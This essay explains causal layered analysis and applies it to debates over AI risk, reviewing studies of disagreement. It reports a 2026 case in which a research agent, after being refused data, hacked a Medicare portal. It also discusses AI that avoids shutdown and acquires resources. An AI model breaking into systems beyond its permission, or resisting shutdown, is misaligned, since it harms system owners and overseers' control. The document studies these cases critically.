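Inayatullah studied political science at the University of Hawaii in the 1970s and 1980s, when the department had several rival camps. The empiricists wanted more data and stricter methods. The poststructuralists, who study how language and power shape what people accept as true, found debates about elections trivial because they left out culture, class and language. A third camp cared more about creating shared meaning through conversation. James Dator, who ran the department's futures programme, taught students to combine theory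 with practical work on the futures people wanted. Inayatullah recalls changing his position every few years, and he later looked for a method that could include all these approaches.

Inayatullah got the idea of looking beneath official positions from the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung. Galtung thought that nations act on old civilisational codes, including attitudes to nature, women and outsiders, and he found similar codes in the expansion of the United States and the rise of Rome. Inayatullah concluded that anyone who wants to understand a nation's visible actions should look for their historical causes, then the worldview around them, and finally the origin myths that give them meaning, and the four levels follow this order.

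Inayatullah took the idea of the episteme, a historical frame of knowledge that limits what people in a given period can know or ask, from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A demographer working within such a frame asks how fast a population will grow, while Inayatullah asks why researchers forecast population rather than community, and why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption.

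Inayatullah wanted to do more than collect perspectives, because that would leave every frame as good as every other. He borrowed the vertical arrangement from the Indian spiritual teacher P. R. Sarkar, who described the mind as a set of shells and moral and spiritual progress as movement through them.

Inayatullah says that the method's usefulness is "not in predicting the future" but in creating alternative futures. He does not deny that forecasts can be accurate, but he objects that forecasters usually keep the categories of the present. For example, a city that forecasts demand for parking will discuss how many spaces to build. It could also discuss whether more people might work from home, whether to allocate spaces by lottery, or whether it wants cars in the centre at all. Similarly, someone who asks for the probability of human extinction has already decided which outcome to measure.

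The philosopher Veli Virmajoki, in *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2022), argues that people often cannot conceive of relevant alternatives to the world they know, and that this inability is hard to notice. A facilitator can widen the range of futures a group considers without knowing what the group is still missing.

### The four levels

The questions and answers in this table are adapted from Inayatullah, who uses water shortages to explain how a facilitator sorts what people say.

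| Level | What the facilitator asks | An answer that belongs there | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | What are the headlines? | Our district will probably run short of water within three years | Governments or companies |
| Social causes | Which social, economic and technical factors explain them? | There would be no shortage if the government managed water better | Several groups in partnership |
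| Worldview | Which deeply held views lie behind these factors, and who sees it differently? | Water should belong to a green public system and not to a market | Citizens and voluntary associations |
| Myth or metaphor | What story or image sums it up? | God gave the earth to people to use as they wish | Leaders and artists |

The litany consists of the trends and complaints that appear in the news, usually unconnected to one another. People often respond by feeling helpless or asking why someone else doesn't act. Inayatullah describes litany statements as rarely questioned and also as easy to check. A published figure for cancer cases among Australian women fits both descriptions, but a headline announcing that AI will take everyone's job fits only the first.

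At the second level, participants explain the headline. If more women are diagnosed with cancer, the reason might be better screening, more smoking, or stress and poor diet caused by longer working hours. The right policy depends on the explanation, and if the reason is better screening, the headline is not alarming. Most academic and policy analysis takes place at this level. Analysts may dispute the data, but they generally accept someone else's description of the problem.

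The third level concerns those terms. Inayatullah shows how they affect policy by analysing population growth in three ways. If the problem is too many people, governments should lower the birth rate. If the problem is that women have too little power, laws on equality matter more than advertisements for family planning. If the problem is unequal use of resources, the focus shifts to the environmental policies of rich countries. A facilitator can look for worldviews in the interests of particular groups, in ideologies, in civilisations such as the Confucian or Islamic, or in epistemes. Business audiences often find the word "worldview" too philosophical, so Inayatullah suggests asking them for "stakeholder perspectives" instead.

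Answers at the fourth level are short: a proverb, an image, or sometimes an advertising slogan. In workshops outside the West, Inayatullah found that people rarely thought of the future as a fork in the road. Participants from Asia and the Pacific compared it to a tree with many branches, a carpet woven by God, or a car with a blindfolded driver. He advises facilitators to politely stop anyone who starts explaining a metaphor at length, because one that needs explaining will not persuade people.

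People often confuse the metaphor level with the first level because headlines also use catchy phrases. "Hospital errors kill 100,000 Americans a year" reports a problem, and the usual response is to retrain individual doctors. Below it, Inayatullah finds causes such as long shifts, badly designed hospitals and poor communication, and below those, a scientific outlook that is good for solving some problems but less good for listening to patients. "The patient will see you now" is a metaphor because it reverses the relationship between doctor and patient.

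### Down, across and up again

A session takes half a day or a full day and suits groups of five to a few dozen people. Inayatullah recommends holding it after the participants have gathered a lot of information, when they are likely to feel overwhelmed by it. Before the analysis, the facilitator explains the theory, describes earlier cases and usually runs a short game.

The group first works down the levels. Inayatullah describes a city council's workshop on ageing in which the facilitator asked people to write news headlines about ageing and then to say what had prompted them. She formed four groups to represent different generations, from older people to Generation Y, and asked each to look at the headlines from its generation's position. Finally, she asked how each generation felt, and the answers ranged from "I'm out of here" to "The future is ours". She took the participants through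 all four levels without using the theoretical vocabulary.

Next, the group moves across to rival worldviews. In the game, players at one table speak for the litany, those at another for the system and those at a third for the metaphors, while each person at a fourth table plays a different stakeholder. Somebody proposes a headline and the tables respond in turn, often until the headline changes. Inayatullah describes a game about letting civil servants work from home. The players representing the ministry were supposed to develop a policy, but they turned out to think the workers were lazy. At a university, the players representing managers, professors and students all welcomed working from home. The objection came from the player representing a wife and mother, who expected more work and less control over the house once her husband was home all day.

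The choice of stakeholders limits what a group can discover. In 2001, managing directors in the Australian pharmaceutical industry discussed why a child might fail to get the right medicine. For makers of generic drugs, the problem was that medicines were too expensive and the government did too little to promote alternatives. Biomedical start-ups wanted more incentives for innovation, and the large drug companies objected to government control of subsidies. Despite these differences, everyone assumed that the future of health depended on drugs. Inayatullah concluded that the group would have needed citizens, wellness associations and alternative practitioners to question this assumption. A discussion of AI among developers and regulators could have a similar gap, for instance if nobody present doubted that the systems should be built.

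The group then works back up through the levels, starting from a new metaphor. Staff at a state library replaced their old metaphor for themselves, "keeper of the collection", with "innovator in the gardens". At the worldview level, librarians would stop being the sole experts and would create and select material with visitors. At the system level, the library would offer workshops and 3-D printing as well as books. At the top level, its budget would depend on how many people came in rather than how many books they borrowed. Inayatullah insists on such changes in systems and measures. A library whose budget still depended on lending books would have little reason to do anything else.

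The levels also separate quick measures from slow ones. The Bangkok group started with traffic jams and a shortage of roads, then blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and, beneath it, the belief that the city is better and rural people are stupid. It favoured integrated transport planning like Singapore's in the short term and moving activity out of the capital in the medium term, but changing what people admired would take much longer.

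Moving down through the levels sometimes produces little. Inayatullah calls a 1995 session on university budgets his least satisfying. The senior managers could hardly think about money outside the administrative system on which their jobs depended. They did produce four scenarios, including a virtual university and the collapse of the Australian university system, which helped them agree on what they wanted. The method works less well when participants have too much at stake to question the arrangement they are analysing, and this may be true of some people who work for AI companies.

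### An illustration: the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

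OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs, and nobody there dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email and three months after the breach. Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

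Public statements about the breach frame it in at least two ways. One treats it as a matter of accountability. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." The other treats it as an accident from which developers and governments should learn together. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took this view before a parliamentary inquiry, although he admitted that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he called the agent's behaviour accidental, attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the situation, and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites.

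The table below illustrates the method and does not report the results of a workshop. The policies come from proposals and statements made after the breach. The headlines, the aviation metaphor and the measures of success are invented.

| Level | Accountability | Shared learning |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | "OpenAI hacked Medicare and kept quiet for months" | "New kind of AI accident exposes weak government website" |
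| Social causes | Companies profit from building capable systems quickly; criminal law does not clearly cover what an AI agent does | The agent had live internet access; the portal had a flaw; official procedures assumed a malicious attacker |
| Worldview | Whoever builds and runs a powerful system must answer for what it does | Nobody fully understands these systems yet, so those who do understand something must share it |
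| Metaphor | A loaded gun | A near miss in aviation |
| Policies | A regulator with large penalties; independent tests; a crime of failing to prevent harm by one's AI model | Staff exchanges between government and AI companies; faster warnings; no live internet access in research; safer websites |
| Measure of success | Share of developers that pass an independent test | Share of known flaws that agencies repair before anyone exploits them |

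The loaded gun image comes from Tony Burke, Australia's minister for home affairs, whom Information Age quotes as saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It puts the responsibility on the owner. News reports about a "rogue" bot instead suggest an animal that has left the herd, which makes it easier to forget who was running the agent. People can use both images without noticing that they imply different culprits.

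Reading across the table also shows where the two sides agree. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, which supporters of accountability also want. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* combines the two worldviews. It recommends exploring secondments to AI companies, but it also says that market incentives to develop AI quickly should be matched by equally strong incentives for safety, with consequences for harmful conduct.

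The sharper dispute is about criminal penalties. Supporters of the learning view can argue that engineers who fear prosecution will hide their mistakes, which is why some aviation authorities let pilots report errors confidentially. Supporters of accountability can reply that OpenAI took four weeks to report a breach it had already documented, even though it faced no such penalty. The group could then investigate whether companies report more or fewer incidents when the law punishes the failure to prevent them.

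Limiting the analysis to two columns is also a choice, since other people saw the breach differently. OpenAI has a partnership for a large data centre in Sydney that still needs planning approval. Abigail Boyd, a Greens politician who chairs an inquiry into data centres in New South Wales, told The Straits Times that the state must consider the social harms of AI when it decides on such projects. On this view, the question is whether a community should let the company build there. The obvious policies concern land, water and energy, and cybersecurity is only one of the reasons for refusing.

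To go back up, a group needs a metaphor that people with different worldviews can use. One candidate is a laboratory where scientists work with dangerous germs. Their work is useful and accidents sometimes happen, but they need approved containment before they start, and nobody would accept a month's delay in reporting a leak. For AI, this might mean that a company must show an inspector how it contains an agent before running it without the usual safeguards. The new measure could be the time between discovering a breach and telling the government, with a limit of 72 hours, which Australia already sets for firms that have to disclose an intrusion. OpenAI took 29 days. The government would also need its own target, because the message took so long to reach the prime minister's office.

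The laboratory metaphor has a weakness. Companies sell agents for customers to use on the open internet, whereas nobody sells germs to the public. A group that adopted the metaphor might write good rules for research but neglect the products.

### What happened when people applied it to AI

Some of the earliest discussion of AI in this tradition was about rights for robots rather than danger. Inayatullah used the idea to show how a strange possibility can make people see existing rights as the result of political struggles. Later, participants in a project for a national education ministry summed up four possible school systems in metaphors about food. In a market-led system, pupils chose from a menu. In a bureaucratic one, the ministry force-fed them, and if nothing changed, it would go on spoon-feeding them. In the fourth future, they were "AI-fed" by a system that predicted what each of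 them needed. Inayatullah reports this last metaphor without saying whether the participants welcomed it. The metaphors make clear, as a forecast of test scores would not, that somebody else decides what the pupil eats in every future but the first.

The most sustained work on AI is by the Australian researcher Elissa Farrow. Her 2019 article, *To augment human capacity*, applies the four levels to the evolution of AI and, as its title suggests, considers AI as something that could add to what people can do. Although an article of this kind cannot show which story about AI the public believes, it can show that the choice of story matters, because a government that expects AI to add to human abilities will plan for different skills and institutions from one that expects it to replace workers.

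Farrow also held two workshops on the subject, in which 15 participants made over 180 recorded contributions, or about twelve each. The record is detailed for so few people, and it gives readers more than the facilitator's summary. But 15 people are too few to show how common an opinion is, and a participant who spoke often could account for much of the material. Results like these are most useful as a source of questions for larger and more varied groups.

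Another application examined the slogan that AI is "the new electricity", which the computer scientist Andrew Ng made popular. The slogan suits the method because it is both a headline and a metaphor. Electricity is a general supply that enters every home and factory, so people who think of AI this way will ask how to extend access, keep prices down and make the wiring safe. They are less likely to ask whether a society could refuse it. The comparison also leaves out systems like the Medicare agent, which looked for another way in when it was denied access.

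A small workshop in 2024 used PLACARD, a technique that combines causal layered analysis with design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of a problem and its solution. The organisers said it ended up being more about method than AI. Participants have to learn the difference between a worldview and a metaphor before they can apply it, and a group with one day to discuss AI may spend much of it on vocabulary. The city council's facilitator avoided this by asking plain questions.

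These applications describe how people think about the dangers of AI, but none of them shows how dangerous AI is. Researchers can compare the descriptions with the surveys and experiments on why people disagree.

### Objections and replies

Results depend heavily on the facilitator, who chooses the stakeholders, decides which level a remark belongs to and often writes the summary. A facilitator who thinks of AI as a weapon could easily find that metaphor in whatever people say. Inayatullah sees part of the danger. He warns facilitators against behaving as the expert in the room and advises them to draw on the participants' knowledge and show an understanding of worldviews they do not share. But he gives outsiders no way to check whether facilitators follow this advice. An organiser could do more by keeping the participants' exact words, letting them correct the summary, and having a second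 person sort the remarks independently.

That second person might well sort them differently, and so might a second group. One group could file "companies are racing each other" under social causes, while another treated the race as a metaphor. Inayatullah thinks this hardly matters, because the levels exist to provoke new thinking, and arguing about where an idea belongs defeats that purpose. His reply is fair for a workshop that only needs ideas. If one group chooses a loaded gun as its metaphor and another chooses a germ laboratory, a government has two proposals to consider instead of one. But the reply fails if someone presents the result as public opinion. Inayatullah himself sets a higher standard for academic work, with interviews, several sources of data, and surveys to find out which metaphor resonates most. A sponsor who wants to quote a workshop in support of a law should have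 to meet that standard too.

Critics can also object to the word "causal". In the philosophy of science, a common test is that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The missing block on internet access passes this test in the Medicare case, because the agent could not have reached the portal without a connection. It is much less clear that Australians would have suffered fewer breaches if they had told a different story about technology. Inayatullah answers that causality is complex, has many variables and is "driven by narrative". He also claims that worldviews do more than cause a problem, because they determine what people count as the problem. This second point is better, but it concerns meaning rather than cause. It would be clearer to say that the upper two levels contain causes and the lower two contain the reasons why people give those causes weight.

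A metaphor can still affect events through the people who believe it. Managers at a national bank wanted to set up a centre of excellence for knowledge. During the analysis they realised that success in their bank depended on "who you know" rather than what you know, and Inayatullah concluded that the centre would have failed. Someone could test this causal claim by comparing promotions with qualifications. Groups working on AI could likewise treat their deeper findings as testable guesses about what would block a policy.

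Peter Bishop, another futures researcher, raised a different problem, which is that the method seems to rank deep values above plain facts. Inayatullah concedes that it values depth more, but he says the aim is to keep moving between levels and that staying at the bottom can be as disastrous as staying at the top. The Medicare case supports Bishop's worry. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and lets its agents use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity. These are second-level repairs. They required no new metaphor, and a group that spent its day looking for one might never have proposed them. Worldviews matter more for the remaining questions,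 such as whether the public should trust a company's claim that its repairs work.

The hardest objection to answer is the lack of evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Inayatullah writes that strategies from the game are more likely to succeed because players have consulted all four levels. He supports this with case histories, mostly of workshops, but doesn't compare groups that used the method with similar groups that did not. Participants often report a sudden insight, but they might have had one in any well-run discussion that gave them a day away from work. The case histories also tend to end with the new strategy, so readers rarely learn its long-term results.

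No experiment could show whether a decision about the distant future was right, but researchers could test some of what causal layered analysis should achieve before the decision is made. They could give several groups the same briefing on the Medicare breach, then randomly assign some to use causal layered analysis and the others to hold an ordinary discussion of the same length. Judges who did not know which method each group had used could count the distinct policies each group proposed. Participants could also write a short statement of the view they most disagree with, and people who hold that view could say whether they recognise it. If the groups that used the four levels did no better on either test, an organiser would have little reason to spend a day on them.

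## The worldviews beneath disagreements about AI risk

A dispute about AI may have sources other than the rival worldviews that facilitators expect to find when they use causal layered analysis. Two people who share values can still disagree about what will happen or what would cause it, or use the same word in different senses. A group needs to know the source of its dispute because new evidence can change people's forecasts but cannot determine how much they should value human company.

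### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often turn to AI. They collected 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and had three language models analyse the transcripts. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, and broke the argument for each into premises of five types:

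- **Facts** about the present or past, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs".
- **Forecasts**, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually".
- **Causal claims**, such as "good AI systems can stop rogue ones".
- **Definitions**, such as "true connection means being deeply understood".
- **Value judgements**, such as "human company is better than a machine's".

The models had to supply at least one premise that speakers had left unstated for 76% of the conclusions. Speakers stated 91% of their factual premises but only 57% of their value judgements, perhaps because they thought the rest were obvious.

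The models then compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged whether one person could hold both. On extinction, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with only 26% on AI companionship, since a chatbot may comfort some lonely people and also replace other people's partners. For each contradictory pair, the models identified the premises that clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled the root.

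The table gives the share of root disagreements that were about each type of premise. The figures in brackets show what each share would be if speakers disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) | 11% (17%) |
| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (16%) |
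| Companionship | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) | 33% (26%) |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The companionship figure for values covers all disagreements, not only root ones. Disputes over extinction and jobs were mostly about causes and forecasts. In the companionship debate, causal claims were still the largest source of disagreement, but values and definitions came up more than expected. That could be due to chance, because the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

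The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are typical of people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people can manage the risk, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system forever. Four of their seven disagreements stem from different forecasts of whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The rest depend on whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a risk that allows no second chance.

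Values matter more in the disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without help. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average is an emergency if it harms many of them.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They worked from model-written summaries and did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Pairing people who never met can also suggest a disagreement that may not exist. The models matched Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, and identified a disagreement over the worth of artificial company. But Huberman was talking about AI personas on dating apps,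 and might have judged a chatbot for isolated people differently.

A more serious limit is that the method compares people discussing the same topic, so it helps little with disputes over which topic deserves attention, and many disputes about AI policy are of that kind. The models judged a conclusion by the economist Paul Krugman incompatible with one by the AI researcher Andrew Ng but found no conflicting premises. Krugman was discussing whether automation is destroying jobs at an unusual rate, while Ng was arguing that talk of superintelligence distracts from problems such as job losses.

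The five types also omit disagreements about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about extinction because he thinks nobody can test them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns of extinction, describes step by step how an AI system might escape. The models classified the root of this dispute as partly factual and partly causal, but Koçak and colleagues recognise that the two men disagree about which claims are admissible.

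### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute study in which the sceptics initially put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned participants put it at 25%. The two groups spent eight weeks talking to each other in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of these 11.

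The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and held about 35 moderated video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

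Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. A good crux must be both uncertain and important. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a breakthrough in controlling AI. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% with the breakthrough and rise to 29.7% without it. If the person is consistent, the average of these estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal the original estimate, and it does: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. At least half the participants in each group had a crux about as informative as this one.

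The groups had different cruxes. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI system seeking power. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

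The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

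They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the record of intelligent species, noting that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

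The worldviews that the study found beneath the forecasts concerned how the world works and which evidence to trust, more than what is good. Koçak and colleagues cite the study as independent support for their view that disputes about AI risk are not mainly moral. This support is weaker than it looks, because people asked for probabilities have little occasion to argue about morality. The study's researchers also chose participants because they strongly disagreed, so the results do not show how common either outlook is. The disagreement is unlikely to have been a misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

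Some forecasts from the earlier tournament can already be checked. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. In July 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts against the assumption that AI will change slowly, but it is not evidence of how systems will behave once they are powerful.

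One sceptic thought the remaining gap should not affect policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity are both far too high. A group that has to choose a policy could ask early whether its members agree, which might help it avoid weeks of argument about odds.

### Hidden assumptions in academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied published research instead of conversations. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases, for papers that linked AI with existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or loss of control. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and kept 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

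They report that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and take success in games or benchmarks as a sign of general intelligence. A considerable share move from AI to artificial general intelligence without defining the latter, and some assume that consciousness will appear as software improves. Many calculate dates and probabilities. Almost none discuss the chips, money, political decisions or companies that any future AI would depend on. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in intelligence implausible.

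From these findings they derived a checklist for readers. In shortened form, it asks:

1. Does the author compare machines with people, and infer general ability from games or benchmarks?
2. Does the argument switch from AI to general intelligence, and what would prove that such a system had arrived?
3. Does the author expect steady, exponential or uncertain growth, and treat a catastrophe as something one can calculate?
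4. Does the argument take account of money, materials, ownership and regulation?
5. Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from drawing attention to AI?

The first four questions are worth asking anyone, including people who predict that progress will stall. The fifth needs more care, because an author with something to gain may still be right.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A survey of 81 papers can show that many authors argue badly, but the strength of a case depends on its best arguments. They also admit that critics seem to publish outside these databases, and they cite an earlier review that found blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The 81 papers may therefore have been a poor sample of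 both sides even in 2024.

The description is also dated. Newer work pays more attention to economics and institutions. *The Problem*, a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in part that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are commercially useful. Researchers can also now study real incidents, such as the Medicare breach, instead of relying on theory alone. AI has kept improving fast, so anyone who relies on Thorstad's bottlenecks has to explain why they have not yet slowed it down. The complaint about calculated probabilities still applies, although the better recent studies state their uncertainty openly.

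### Sudden catastrophe and gradual collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the standard argument for a sudden catastrophe to two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve most goals. A superintelligent machine with the harmless task of making paperclips might therefore prevent people from turning it off and use up the materials they need to live. It would not have to be conscious to do this. People who accept this argument expect a single decisive event, and want strict controls before anyone builds such a machine because they think nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

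Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. In an imagined 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

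The hypotheses differ in where the damage starts, how it spreads and how fast it becomes irreversible. In the decisive case, one system has access to everything and nothing constrains it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each harm part of society, and the harms reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh recommends central control and international monitoring for the decisive case, like that of nuclear weapons, and for the accumulative case, separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do.

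Critics can object that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 spread from one region to the rest. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, and societies recovered from the disruption. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore better supported as a warning of a global catastrophe than of a permanent one.

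It is useful to a group in either form, because people who disagree about priorities can discuss how the harms are causally connected. Someone who works on surveillance and someone who works on extinction can ask whether surveillance makes extinction more likely. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest how such a connection could work. Violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world can no longer deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system with the wrong goals. They rightly call for more research on it, since neither they nor Kasirzadeh measure how strong the links are.

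### What counts as a catastrophe

People may also disagree about what there is to lose. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk has rested on a "techno-utopian approach" with three pillars. Transhumanism holds that going beyond present human biology would be valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, however many people share it. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in at least some decisions.

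Someone who holds these views might argue that a person's life matters as much in ten thousand years as it does now. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today, and technology could make their lives longer and happier. On this view, an event that ruled out this future would be much worse than its death toll suggests, so preventing it should come before most other aims.

Cremer and Kemp object that these values are built into the definition of the risk. Bostrom counts permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.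 They accept that an unpopular view may still be correct. They want researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from whether it would be bad, and a wider public to judge which risks are worth taking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study shows that a definition can matter a lot even when it doesn't involve transhumanism. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excluded disasters that killed most people if the survivors eventually recovered. When the researchers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, compared with 20% for existential catastrophe.

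But the critique does not refute the main argument about AI, because people can object to a machine that might kill those now alive without caring about distant descendants. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether it is likely. The three pillars matter more when a group decides how much present benefit to give up for a small reduction in the risk, because a longtermist will give up far more.

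### Three stories about who should decide

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups that also disagree about who should control AI. It uses one text to represent each group: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI affects marginalised communities.

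| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI is** | A probable cause of extinction if it surpasses people | A multiplier of human intelligence | A tool that reflects the power of whoever controls it |
| **What to fear** | Systems with goals of their own | Stagnation and regulation | Deeper inequality |
| **Who should act** | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities that AI affects |
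| **What they should do** | Create a global "off switch" | Build faster | Share control of research and refuse harmful systems |

Each position has a reasonable case. If a single mistake could kill everyone, competing companies should not be free to make it. If new technology has relieved poverty and disease, delaying it also leads to deaths, although nobody can name the people it would have saved. If AI already harms people with little power, a debate among experts about superintelligence can leave those people out again.

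Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution. This charge is too broad, since a forecast of what will happen unless people act still leaves them a choice. The problem arises when a speaker allows only one remedy, and a facilitator can then ask what else might work. A single text is also weak evidence about a whole movement. DAIR's text describes how the institute does research and was never meant as a complete policy on AI.

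They instead recommend pragmatism, which judges policies by their observable results. This is good advice for discriminatory software, since officials can measure the results and correct the policy. But applying it to an irreversible disaster assumes part of what is in dispute, because MIRI argues that nobody would be around to observe the result. Pragmatism is also a worldview, so people who hold it should expect the same questions as everyone else.

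### When to ask about worldviews

Asking about worldviews helps most when people accept the same facts but still reach opposite conclusions. Two parents may disagree in this way about their daughter's companion chatbot, and they could talk about what they think a friend is for. Asking also helps when people demand different kinds of evidence, because someone who distrusts theory and someone who relies on it can then look for a test that both would accept.

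Explaining why people hold a view does harm when it replaces an answer to that view. Andreessen's manifesto, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, dismisses its critics as Luddites and communists. People on the other side do something similar when they explain concern about extinction by pointing to its wealthy donors or its resemblance to religion. Loi and colleagues point out that talk of distant risks does not threaten AI companies' profits. That may explain why some executives like the subject, but it has no bearing on whether a system will resist being switched off. Researchers can investigate that by trying to shut systems down in a test environment.

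A speaker's interests do matter when the group has to take the speaker's word for something, such as OpenAI's assurance about its monitoring after the Medicare breach. Outsiders cannot easily check that assurance, so they can fairly ask what the company gains if they believe it, and look for an independent test. The group doesn't need these precautions when it can examine an argument's premises for itself.

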